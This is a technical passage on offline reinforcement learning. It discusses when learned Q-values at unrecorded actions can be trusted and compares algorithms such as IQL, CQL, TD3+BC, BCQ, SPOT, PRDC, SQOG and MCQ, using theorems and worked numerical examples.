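| Recorded values | IQL, $\tau = 0.9$ | SQL, $\kappa = 1$ | XQL, $\kappa = 1$ |
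|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10, equally frequent | 9 | 8 | 9.3 |
| −100, 0 and 10, equally frequent | −0.5 | 6 | 8.9 |
| 99 actions at 10 and one at 20 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 15.4 |

The methods' settings are not equivalent, so the columns do not rank them. One disastrous action sharply lowers IQL's estimate but barely changes XQL's. If the single 20 in the last row comes from a lucky or overrated action, it distorts XQL's estimate most. XQL's exponential also makes training difficult, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, and *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) proposes a way to stabilize it.

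Xu and colleagues mixed expert and random data to test the effect of bad actions. On Walker2d, SQL scored near 100 even when only 5% of the data came from the expert, while IQL's score fell sharply as that share shrank. They also found that IQL's exponential imitation weights match XQL's loss for $V$ rather than IQL's own expectile loss, so the extracted policy differs from the one its values imply.

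Another of their experiments supports the main claimed benefit of in-sample learning. They deleted AntMaze transitions, most heavily near the goal, and compared SQL with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses the same type of penalty but evaluates actions sampled from its policy. In the hardest version of the large maze, CQL's score fell from 38.4 to 0 and its average squared Bellman error reached 300.5. SQL's score fell from 50.2 to 34.2, with an error of 2.6.

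### The in-sample optimal policy and its gap

Suppose now that value learning works perfectly. The best possible result is then the in-sample optimal policy, whose values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a' \text{ recorded in } s'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Each application of the right-hand side brings any two candidate Q-functions closer by at least the factor $\gamma$, so in a table of recorded pairs repeated updates converge to a single answer. The resulting policy can beat every trajectory in the dataset by stitching pieces of them together, but it cannot use an action that nobody recorded. Mao and colleagues write the remaining loss as

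$$\epsilon_{\mathcal{D}} = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{In}})$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^*$ the best policy of all and $\pi^*_{\text{In}}$ the in-sample optimal one.

In a task with one state that never ends, suppose a torque $a$ gives a reward of $1-(a-0.6)^2$ at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ideal torque of 0.6 returns 100. If the dataset contains torques of 0.3 and 0.5, a policy limited to recorded actions can return at most 99. If it contains only 0.1, the policy returns 75. More copies of the same torques would not bring either return closer to 100. If the dataset contained 0.6, extrapolation could not improve the return.

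### Generalisation across states

In-sample methods never evaluate the Q-function in their targets on unseen actions, but they still generalise across states. With continuous states, they would achieve very little otherwise. Mao and colleagues write that these methods "completely eschew generalization", which is true of actions in the targets but not of states.

Most recorded states come with only one action. If the networks fitted every state separately, IQL's loss functions would therefore make $V(s)$ equal to $Q(s,a)$ for that action, whatever $\tau$ is. Each target would become $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and $Q$ would only add up the rewards that followed in the same trajectory. A walk from A to B and another from B to C could be combined only if both included exactly the same posture at B. The policy would have one action to imitate in each state, so the weights would change nothing. IQL's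 success on the large mazes, where the data contain few or no near-optimal routes, therefore implies that its networks generalise across similar states. Kostrikov and colleagues also say that the network's ability to generalise lets it find the value of the best available action.

Pooling means assuming that a torque that worked in a neighbouring posture would work about as well in this one, even though the data doesn't include that torque in this exact posture. IQL therefore relies on a form of mild extrapolation, but how far it extrapolates depends on the networks, not on an explicit distance limit. For instance, two positions on either side of a thin maze wall have similar coordinates, and a network that pools them will overestimate the value of the one on the wrong side.

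When trajectories are broken up, a next state may also have no recorded action, and the network then has to infer its $V$ from other states. Targets can therefore be inaccurate even when training uses only recorded actions.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

IQL remains in use. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it to learn reward values without evaluating unseen actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from it that a policy can improve without explicitly maximising over unsupported actions.

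In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) train a chain of policies. Each may move only a limited distance from the one before, but the last can end up further from the data than a single step would allow. In one set of experiments, they kept IQL's value learning and changed only how the policy was extracted. Additional steps helped on Hopper's medium-replay data. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, the longer chains collapsed at a setting where a single step of weighted imitation still did well. Building the value targets from recorded actions did not protect a policy that later moved too far from those actions.

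In *Mitigating OOD overoptimism via in-sample value function in offline reinforcement learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that avoiding unseen actions altogether harms generalisation. Their method lets the learner evaluate these actions but uses the in-sample expectile to restrain their values, while recorded actions keep their standard Bellman updates. They report significant gains across a range of D4RL tasks. However, the restraint depends on an accurate expectile, which can be too high after lucky transitions or too low where good actions are rare.

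## When is the learned value of a nearby unseen action reliable?

A policy that improves on the recorded actions must rely on the learned value of at least one unseen action. Training never checks that value, so any reason to trust it must come from how the network and the task behave between neighbouring actions. Mao and colleagues give one such reason in a theorem about a single training step.

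### How one training step moves a neighbour's value

Suppose the dataset contains the action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde a$ is an unseen action close to it. Write $\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$ for the Bellman target, and $\delta(a) = \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)$ for the Bellman error, the gap between target and prediction. A gradient step at $a$ with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the network's weights by $\alpha\,\delta(a)\,\nabla Q(s,a)$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The same weights produce the value of $\tilde a$, which therefore changes by approximately

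$$\alpha\,\langle \nabla Q(s,\tilde a),\, \nabla Q(s,a)\rangle\,\delta(a)$$

The inner product is the neural tangent kernel again. If $\tilde a$ were in the dataset, an update there would move its value in the direction of its own error, $\delta(\tilde a)$. The update at $a$ has roughly the same effect on the value of $\tilde a$ if the inner product is positive and the two errors are similar. Mao and colleagues derive both properties from Lipschitz conditions. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between those inputs.

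| Quantity that must be Lipschitz in the action | Constant |
|---|---|
| learned value $Q$ | $K_Q$ |
| gradient of $Q$ with respect to the weights | $K_g$ |
| reward | $K_R$ |
| probability of each possible next state | $K_P$ |

They also assume that no learned value exceeds $Q_{\max}$ in size and no gradient norm exceeds $g_{\max}$.

The condition on the gradient controls the inner product. Moving from $a$ to $\tilde a$ changes the gradient by at most $K_g\|\tilde a - a\|$, so

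$$\langle \nabla Q(s,\tilde a), \nabla Q(s,a)\rangle \ge \|\nabla Q(s,a)\|^2 - K_g\|\tilde a - a\|\,\|\nabla Q(s,a)\|$$

The right-hand side cannot be negative as long as

$$\|\tilde a - a\| \le \frac{\|\nabla Q(s,a)\|}{K_g}$$

This is the theorem's distance condition. A learning rate of at most $1/g_{\max}^2$ then keeps $\alpha$ times the inner product between 0 and 1. The other three Lipschitz conditions limit how much the Bellman error can differ between the two actions. Together they give

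$$Q_{\theta'}(s,\tilde a) = Q_\theta(s,\tilde a) + C_1\big(\delta(\tilde a) + C_2\|\tilde a - a\|\big) + O(\|\theta'-\theta\|^2)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step. $C_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and the size of $C_2$ is at most $K_Q + K_R + \gamma K_P|\mathcal{S}|Q_{\max}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. If $\tilde a$ is very close to $a$, the term with $C_2$ is small, and the value of $\tilde a$ moves roughly as a true update there would have moved it.

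### A worked update

For example, suppose a learner has two weights and the features $(0.5, a)$. It predicts $Q(a) = 0.5\,w_1 + a\,w_2$, so the gradient with respect to the weights at any action is the feature pair. The recorded action is 0.9, its Bellman error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Action | Inner product with the gradient at 0.9 | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.15 | +0.575 |
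| 0.9 (recorded) | 1.06 | +0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | +0.485 |
| −0.2 | 0.07 | +0.035 |
| −0.9 | −0.56 | −0.28 |

If the action 0.8 were in the dataset and also had an error of 1, an update there would raise its value by 0.445. The update at 0.9 raises the value at 0.8 by 0.485, which is close. An update at −0.9 for an error of 1 would raise the value there by 0.53, but the update at 0.9 lowers it by 0.28.

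In this example $K_g$ is 1 and the gradient norm at 0.9 is about 1.03, so the distance condition covers every action down to about −0.13. The action −0.2 is outside this range, but its value still moves in the right direction, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If actions range from −1 to 1, the largest permitted learning rate is 0.8.

### From the direction of an update to an accurate value

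The theorem guarantees even the direction only when the error at the unseen action is large enough. Suppose the constants allow $C_2$ to be as large as 12. The Bellman errors at the recorded action, 0.9, and the unseen action, 0.8, can then differ by 1.2, so if the error at 0.9 is 1, the error at 0.8 can be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2. The step at 0.9 raises the value of 0.8 even if that value already exceeds its own target. Late in training, when the error at 0.9 is close to zero, an error of up to 1.2 can remain at 0.8. The one-state loop with $c = 1.01$ ended this way.

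The theorem also covers only one step on one sample. Suppose the two-weight learner's only transition leads back to the same state with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, both weights start at zero, and the target may use any action within 0.1 of the recorded 0.9. The highest value is then always at 1.0. For every 1.06 that a step adds to the prediction, it adds $0.99 \times 1.15 = 1.1385$ to the target, so the Bellman error grows by about 3.9% per step. The values diverge even though the action 1.0 always meets the distance condition. The theorem holds for each step taken alone, but $K_Q$ and $Q_{\max}$ have to grow along with the weights.

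Another weakness is the factor $|\mathcal{S}|$ in the bound on $C_2$, which appears because Mao and colleagues bound the change in each next state's probability separately and then sum over all states. With $K_P = 0.001$, 10,000 states and $Q_{\max} = 100$, this term is 990, so at a distance of 0.1 the errors could differ by 99, almost as much as $Q_{\max}$ itself. Dividing the states more finely might lower $K_P$ in proportion if transitions are random and spread over many states, but not if they are deterministic. In a deterministic system, a slightly different torque leads to a slightly different posture, and the probability of the original posture drops from 1 to 0. The transition condition then fails even if the physics is smooth.

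For such systems it makes more sense to require that the next state changes by at most $L_f$ per unit change in the action, and the value by at most $L_V$ per unit change in the state. The discounted value of the next state then changes by at most $\gamma L_V L_f\|\tilde a - a\|$, whatever the number of states. This adds a smoothness condition on states that Mao and colleagues do not need. Lipschitz conditions on learned values and transitions remain common. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses them in its proofs, with a limit on the change in the next-state distribution as a whole.

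An accurate value at the unseen action requires more than any of these conditions on the update. Let $\hat Q$ be the learned value and $Q$ the true one, and suppose that both are Lipschitz in the action, with constants $\hat K$ and $K$. The triangle inequality gives

$$|\hat Q(s,\tilde a) - Q(s,\tilde a)| \le |\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)| + (\hat K + K)\,\|\tilde a - a\|$$

If the learned value is off by 1 at the recorded action, and the learned and true values both have a Lipschitz constant of 10, the learned value of an action 0.05 away is off by at most 2. So the learned value has to be accurate at the recorded action, and both values have to be smooth. A designer can influence how smooth the network is, but the true value's smoothness depends on the task.

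Older theory relied on dense data to show that learned values were accurate. According to *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026), an analysis from 2007 combined smoothness and a regularly shaped action space with a behaviour density bounded away from zero, meaning that the behaviour policy chooses every region of actions with at least some minimum frequency. If an error function with Lipschitz constant 10 equals 1 at some action, it is at least 0.5 everywhere within a distance of 0.05. The behaviour policy visits that region often enough for the error to raise the training loss, and the regular shape rules out thin corners where the region would shrink to almost nothing. A low average loss on the data then implies a small error at every action, including unseen ones. Most offline datasets lack this density, since a trained controller hardly ever tries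 most of the possible torques.

### How smooth are neural networks?

Mao and colleagues consider the conditions on the learned value and its gradient relatively easy to satisfy with neural networks. This is doubtful for ReLU networks. When a ReLU unit switches on or off, the gradient with respect to its incoming weights jumps, so a network of finite width need not have a Lipschitz gradient. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, work with an idealised two-layer ReLU network of infinite width and cite a known result that its gradient features are not Lipschitz either. They satisfy a weaker condition, in which $x$ and $x'$ are two state-action pairs and $\Phi$ is the feature vector whose inner products form the neural tangent kernel:

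$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\| \le \sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x'\|)\,\|x-x'\|} + 2\|x-x'\|$$

For very close actions, the square-root term dominates, and moving a hundred times closer shrinks it only by a factor of ten. The idea behind the distance condition still holds because the features still become similar at small distances, but dividing the gradient norm by $K_g$ no longer gives the permitted distance.

From this condition Li and colleagues derive a limit on how far the learned value at a pair $x$ can differ from that at the nearest recorded pair $x_{\mathcal{D}}$, at distance $d$:

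$$|Q(x) - Q(x_{\mathcal{D}})| \le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x_{\mathcal{D}}\|)\,d} + 2d\right)$$

The inequality limits how much the learned value varies, but not how wrong it can be. A network that assigned 500 to every action would satisfy it. The constant $C$ also depends on the targets the network fits. If bootstrapping inflates all targets tenfold, $C$ grows tenfold too, so the inequality cannot rule out runaway values like those in the one-state loop.

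### Inside and outside the convex hull

Li and colleagues also distinguish interpolation, which stays inside the convex hull of the dataset, from extrapolation, which goes outside it. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of the data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the recorded torques in a state are 0.3 and 0.5, the torque 0.4 lies inside the hull and 0.51 lies outside. Their hull covers state-action pairs, so an average may mix different states as well as different actions. Most recorded states come with only one action, so a hull over the actions in a single state would usually be just one point.

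Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a line from −10 to 10, where an agent moves by at most 1 per step and earns more the closer it is to 10. They trained Q-networks on datasets that covered different parts of the line and mapped the errors, which tended to be low inside the hull and near its edge. They conclude that deep Q-functions interpolate well but extrapolate poorly. The task is favourable because the reward rises steadily and no obstacle interrupts the line.

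A test on the medium datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d compared the learned value of artificial points inside and outside the hull with that of each point's nearest recorded neighbour. The largest differences grew with distance and were smaller for points inside the hull than for most points outside. This confirms the inequality about variation but does not measure error, because both values in each comparison were learned.

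The inequality depends on the distance to the data and has the same form inside and outside the hull. Suppose a vehicle approaches a post and the dataset contains the steering commands −0.8 and 0.8, which pass it on the left and on the right. The command 0 is inside the hull, but it is 0.8 away from both recorded commands and hits the post. The command 0.85 is outside the hull but only 0.05 from a recorded command that worked. In this case, a rule based on distance to the nearest recorded action would correctly favor 0.85 over 0.

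The DOGE algorithm trains a network $g(s,a)$ to predict the distance between randomly drawn actions and the recorded ones, instead of computing the hull. This makes $g(s,a)$ the average distance from $a$ to the actions recorded in state $s$. The policy then maximises the Q-function while keeping its average $g$ below a threshold, by default the average of $g$ over the dataset. If the two steering commands are equally frequent, $g$ is 0.8 at both of them and at every command in between, and the threshold is also 0.8. DOGE would therefore permit the whole interval, including the command that causes the collision, and would reject 0.9, where $g$ is 0.9. Only the Q-function could keep the policy from hitting the post, and it would have to estimate the value of command 0 correctly with no data nearby.

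DOGE still did well on D4RL. Its locomotion total over twelve datasets was 768.6, compared with 717.4 for implicit Q-learning. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, however, it scored 78.7, compared with 90.7 for the more tightly constrained TD3+BC. Li and colleagues also deleted the data from two small areas on the critical routes of the medium and large AntMaze tasks. TD3+BC, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning then performed much worse, while DOGE remained competitive. Because the deletion removed states as well as actions, the test does not isolate the reliability of values at unseen actions.

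The hull is also uninformative when inputs have many dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the existing data. They question whether the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation can predict generalisation. The objection has little force for HalfCheetah, which has only 23 dimensions (17 for the state and 6 for the action), but it would matter for a robot that acts on raw camera images.

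### The neighbourhood of the hull

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, extend the trusted region to points within a fixed radius of the hull. This definition is generous, since the radius may be as large as the hull's diameter. They give two guarantees for the region. The first is the inequality of Li and colleagues. The second is that a continuous learned Q-function is uniformly continuous on the region, so for any tolerance, the learned values at two points differ by less than that tolerance if the points are close enough. This is true of every continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and it does not establish how close the points must be.

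Yao and colleagues argue that the learned value of a recorded action is a suitable target for a neighbouring unseen one. This requires the true value to change little between the two actions. They support this step by citing the continuity of the learned value, but a network can be continuous even when the true value is not. The argument would hold if they separately assumed that the true value is smooth.

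The SQOG algorithm implements this idea by adding random noise to each recorded action and training the value at the noisy action towards the current value at the recorded one. It combines this training term with an ordinary Bellman update and a TD3+BC actor. SQOG doesn't need to compute the hull or its neighbourhood, and Yao and colleagues consider computing them exactly impractical. When they tested different kinds of noise, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 in each action dimension, half the full range of −1 to 1.

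Such a term lowers inflated values near the data and raises values that are too low, but it also shrinks real differences between actions. With the earlier reward $1-(a-0.6)^2$, the recorded torques of 0.3 and 0.5 earn 0.91 and 0.99. The smoothing term alone would assign 0.6 a value between those two, although its true reward is 1. The learned values would then favour 0.5 over the better torque unless the network's generalisation outweighed the smoothing. Yao and colleagues found that a larger weight on this term made it difficult to learn accurate values for the recorded actions.

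The SQOG paper's most direct evidence comes from a simulated double pendulum with one action dimension. The researchers collected 1 million samples from a trained policy and selected the two most frequent states. In each state, they computed the learned values of actions spaced 0.01 apart and estimated the true values by running the policy. The best actions lay in a gap between recorded actions in one state and outside the range of recorded actions in the other. TD3+BC misjudged the values in both regions, while SQOG's estimates were accurate for most actions. This test measures accuracy, which the comparison of learned values on the locomotion data does not, but it covers only two states of one smooth task.

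SQOG averaged 70.7 on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, against 58.2 for TD3+BC and 64.1 for DOGE. The TD3+BC and DOGE scores came from earlier papers. Yao and colleagues say that values outside the neighbourhood remain an open challenge. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* that bootstrapping may amplify errors even at nearby actions. They separate those actions' contribution to the target from the in-sample part so that they can scale it down.

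### What a ReLU network predicts beyond the data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly a ReLU network's predictions become linear outside the training data. They trained networks on simple functions and fitted lines to the predictions along directions leading away from the origin. These lines explained more than 99% of the variation even just beyond the training range. Xu and colleagues also proved that an infinitely wide two-layer network's predictions approach a line at a rate proportional to the inverse of the distance from the origin. Because the predictions become linear, networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions failed outside the training data.

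The torque example shows why this is harmless nearby and harmful further out. Suppose a network has learned the reward $1-(a-0.6)^2$ correctly up to a torque of 0.5, where the slope is 0.2, and continues in a straight line from there:

| Torque | Straight-line prediction | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.9920 | 0.9919 | 0.0001 |
| 0.60 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

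The error grows with the square of the distance from the recorded action. The line also keeps rising past the true optimum, so an unconstrained actor would move to the edge of the permitted torque range. An actor limited to moves of 0.1 from the recorded torque of 0.5 would stop at the best torque.

A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target function is linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover all directions. In experiments where one input was constant, or where some inputs were always negative, the errors outside the data were much larger. Similarly, a robot dataset in which one motor never runs does not determine how the value should change when that motor starts.

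Networks extrapolated better when their activation function resembled the target function. A two-layer network of quadratic units correctly extrapolated a quadratic function, though a four-layer one did not. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that if a network suits the task very well, its values may be reliable across the entire action space. In that case, their approach of keeping the policy close to the data lowers return for no benefit.

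### Contacts, thresholds and scales

The smoothness conditions are least plausible where robots touch things. Suppose a torque of 0.50 lifts the foot just over a step and leads to a return of 100, while 0.49 catches the toe and leads to a return of 10. The Lipschitz constant of the true value is then at least 9,000. If the dataset contains only 0.50, and the learned value fits that return with a Lipschitz constant of 10, the network predicts at least 99.9 for 0.49. Making the network smoother, such as with layer normalisation, does not reduce this error, because the true value changes sharply between the two torques.

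Randomness can smooth such a jump. If the motor adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every command, a command near the threshold clears the step only some of the time. The expected return then changes by at most about 718 per unit of command, so a difference of 0.01 in the command changes it by at most about 7 instead of 90.

Rewards with a threshold violate the condition on the reward, but how much this distorts the learned values depends on what happens next. In AntMaze, a movement that just reaches the goal earns 1 and a slightly weaker one earns 0. If the ant can reach the goal one step later, the true values are 1 and 0.99, so confusing the two movements hardly matters. It matters far more when the agent cannot recover from the weaker movement. For example, Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot leaves a permitted range of postures, so a small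 difference in torque can determine whether the robot earns rewards for many more steps or none.

Distances between actions also depend on the units. Suppose a treatment combines one drug in doses of up to 1,000 milligrams with another in doses of up to 1 milligram. Limiting the combined distance to 0.5 milligrams would hold the first dose almost constant but let the second change by half its range. Rescaling every dimension to run from −1 to 1, as is usual for simulated robots, removes this problem, but equal changes in different dimensions can still affect the value by different amounts. If the value changes by up to 100 per unit of hip torque and up to 1 per unit of ankle torque, keeping its change within 1 allows a change of 0.01 at the hip alone or 1 at the ankle alone. A single radius small enough to be safe for the hip would therefore leave the ankle almost fixed.

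The meaning of a radius also depends on the number of action dimensions. Shifting each of the ant's eight joints by 0.05 moves the action a distance of 0.14. Noise of up to 0.5 in each of HalfCheetah's six motors, as in SQOG, can move an action by as much as 1.22.

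## How do algorithms permit a little extrapolation?

Nobody knows the Lipschitz constants of a real task in advance, so a designer cannot calculate a safe distance from the recorded actions. Algorithms instead limit extrapolation less directly, by restricting how far the policy moves from recorded actions, by reducing the weight of an unseen action's value in the training targets, or both. Most of the algorithms below restrict only the policy, so once it has settled on an unseen action, that action's value enters the target in full.

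### A penalty on distance

TD3+BC makes the smallest change to an ordinary algorithm. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept TD3's Q-learning as it was and added one term to the actor's objective. The actor $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\omega\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2\right], \qquad \omega = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q|}$$

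The first term favours actions with high learned values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action $a$. Suppose the average value is 100, so that $\omega$ is 0.025, and the learned value rises by 10 for each unit of torque above the recorded 0.5. The actor then raises the torque by 0.125, beyond which the penalty grows faster than the weighted value. If the learned value rises by 40 per unit, the actor raises the torque by 0.5. The penalty therefore sets no maximum distance, and a steep but false slope in the Q-function can still take the policy far from the data.

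Dividing by the average value keeps the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning steady whether rewards are large or small. If bootstrapping inflated all values tenfold, $\omega$ would shrink tenfold and the actor would move just as far. Fujimoto and Gu found that replacing 2.5 with 2 or 3 made almost no difference. On some tasks, performance began to fall at 1, which is closer to imitation, and at 4, which is closer to unrestricted reinforcement learning. They also rescaled every feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which helped on many tasks.

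The targets still contain the value of whatever action the actor outputs in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that TD3 has its own safeguard here, because it trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller of their estimates.

When a state has several recorded actions, the penalty pulls the policy towards their average. In the earlier example of a vehicle approaching a post, the recorded commands are −0.8 and 0.8. The average squared distance to them is 1.28 at 0.8 but only 0.64 at 0, the command that hits the post. As with DOGE, only the Q-function can then prevent the collision.

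### Small changes to imitated actions

The batch-constrained algorithm BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their Hopper experiments, copes better with such data. It first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate random samples resembling its training data, to produce plausible actions for a given state. A second network may then shift each generated action $a_i$ by an amount $\xi_i$ of at most $\Phi$ in every dimension. The policy takes the best of the $n$ results:

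$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i+\xi_i} Q(s, a_i+\xi_i), \qquad -\Phi \le \xi_i \le \Phi$$

For the vehicle, a good generator produces commands near −0.8 and near 0.8 but none near 0. With $\Phi = 0.05$, the policy could turn 0.8 into 0.85 but could not reach the post. BCQ imitates the data when $\Phi$ is 0 and $n$ is 1, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when $\Phi$ spans the whole action range and $n$ is unlimited. The shifts let the program find a slightly better action without generating an enormous number of samples.

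BCQ computes its targets from the same kind of candidates in the next state. For each candidate, it averages the estimates from two Q-networks, giving more weight to the smaller estimate. If the estimates are 50 and 60 and the smaller has a weight of 0.75, the result is 52.5. The two networks tend to differ most where data are scarce, so favoring the smaller estimate also steers the policy away from unfamiliar states.

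$\Phi$ limits how far the policy can shift a generated action, but it does not limit which actions the generator produces. If the generator produces a torque that no controller would have applied, the policy can start from there. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that removing the shifts from BCQ was often beneficial.

### Density and the nearest recorded pair

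BCQ has to generate and compare candidates every time it acts. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid that extra work and still keep the policy among actions that the behaviour policy could plausibly have taken. Their algorithm, SPOT, also trains a variational autoencoder, but uses it to estimate how densely the recorded actions lie around a given action. An ordinary actor then maximises

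$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa \log \hat\beta(\pi(s)\,|\,s)\right]$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimated density of the behaviour policy and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty. The original aim was to keep the density above a threshold in every state. With countless states that is impractical, so Wu and colleagues constrained the average instead, and a policy can make up for an implausible action in one state with very ordinary actions elsewhere.

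The logarithm also affects choices between plausible actions. If controllers chose one torque nine times as often as another, SPOT gives the more common torque an advantage of $\kappa \log 9$, or $2.2\kappa$, even when the rarer one is better. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this advantage by applying a fixed penalty outside the behaviour policy's range and none inside it. The policy can then choose freely among plausible actions, provided that the density model places the boundary correctly.

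A density model has another drawback, which is that it describes only what the behaviour policy does in the state at hand. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy borrow actions from similar states. Their algorithm, PRDC, penalises the distance from the policy's state-action pair to the nearest pair anywhere in the dataset:

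$$d(s,a) = \min_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in\mathcal{D}} \sqrt{b^2\|s-\hat s\|^2 + \|a-\hat a\|^2}$$

The factor $b$ determines how much a difference in state counts relative to a difference in action. Suppose the dataset contains the torque 0.5 at position 0 and the torque 0.7 at position 0.02, and the actor outputs 0.68 at position 0. With $b = 2$, the distance is 0.18 to the first pair and about 0.045 to the second, so the penalty pulls the actor towards 0.7, which the dataset does not contain for position 0. With $b = 20$, the distance to the first pair is still 0.18 but the distance to the second is about 0.40, so the penalty pulls the actor towards 0.5.

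When $b$ is very large, PRDC reduces to imitation. When $b$ is near zero, it accepts any torque in the dataset, even one applied in a completely different posture. Between these extremes, PRDC explicitly pools neighbouring states, while implicit Q-learning pools them only implicitly, through its networks. Both methods can wrongly pool positions on opposite sides of a thin maze wall. PRDC stores the dataset in a search tree so that it can find the nearest state-action pair quickly.

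The steering example shows how much the choice of measure matters. For SPOT, the table assumes that the recorded commands scatter around −0.8 and 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that the density model is accurate. A lower number means a weaker penalty.

| Command | TD3+BC: average squared distance | SPOT: minus log density | PRDC: distance to nearest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hits the post) | 0.64 | 30.6 | 0.80 |
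| 0.80 (recorded) | 1.28 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.85 (passes the post) | 1.36 | −0.57 | 0.05 |

SPOT and PRDC discourage the collision and allow the slightly larger turn, but TD3+BC's penalty ranks the three commands in the wrong order. The three measures would agree much more closely on data from a single steady controller.

### Lower values for unseen actions

A designer can also leave the actor free and lower the values that might attract it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the Bellman loss:

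$$\kappa\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the usual target and $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high learned values, such as the current policy. Training pushes the values of those actions down and the values of recorded actions up. One widely used version replaces the average over $\mu$ with a soft maximum over all actions.

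In a table of values, setting the derivative to zero shows the effect on a single action. If the dataset contains the action with frequency $p$ and $\mu$ chooses it with probability $m$, its value becomes

$$Q = y - \kappa\left(\frac{m}{p} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a state has two equally frequent recorded actions and the policy chooses the first 80% of the time. The first action's value ends up $0.6\kappa$ below its target and the second's $0.6\kappa$ above. The policy's average value is therefore $0.36\kappa$ too low, which is the intended pessimism. Kumar and colleagues accept the overestimate for the second action because requiring every action's estimate to be a lower bound would make the estimates unnecessarily pessimistic.

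For an unseen action, $p$ is zero, and in a table nothing would stop its value from falling. The basic proof avoids this problem by assuming that the dataset contains every action in every recorded state. In a network, actions share weights, so if the dataset records a torque of 0.50, the shared weights help keep the value at 0.51 from falling, but they have much less of this effect at −0.90. The formula doesn't measure distance, though, and training pushes down the value of any action that is more probable under $\mu$ than in the data, however close it is to a recorded action.

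Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a penalty makes values drop sharply at the edge of the data and damages the network's ability to generalise. Their milder algorithm, MCQ, assigns doubtful actions a definite target. The program draws an action $\tilde a$ from the current policy, both in the recorded state and in the next one. A variational autoencoder trained on the dataset proposes ten other actions for the same state, and the highest learned value among those ten becomes the target $y'$. The loss for the Q-network combines this with the Bellman loss:

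$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right] + (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,\tilde a)-y')^2\right]$$

If the best of the ten proposals has a learned value of 50, an unseen action's learned value is pulled down towards 50 if it is 80, and up towards 50 if it is 30. An unseen action's value can be too high without doing harm, as long as it doesn't lead the policy to choose actions outside the data. But the same rule also lowers the value of an unseen action that really is better than the recorded ones. With the earlier reward $1-(a-0.6)^2$ and recorded torques of 0.3 and 0.5, this part of the loss pulls the value of the ideal torque, 0.6, down to that of 0.5.

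Lyu and colleagues apply the extra target to every action the policy outputs, including actions that the data support well, because no test reliably separates supported from unsupported actions. Supported actions also receive ordinary Bellman updates, which should outweigh the extra target. This works only if $\rho$ is fairly large. The method did well with $\rho$ between 0.7 and just under 1, but the learned values collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3. At $\rho = 1$ the extra term vanishes, leaving plain soft actor-critic.

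MCQ depends on its imitation model. If the model's action probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), the expected target exceeds the best supported value by at most

$$\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\right)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

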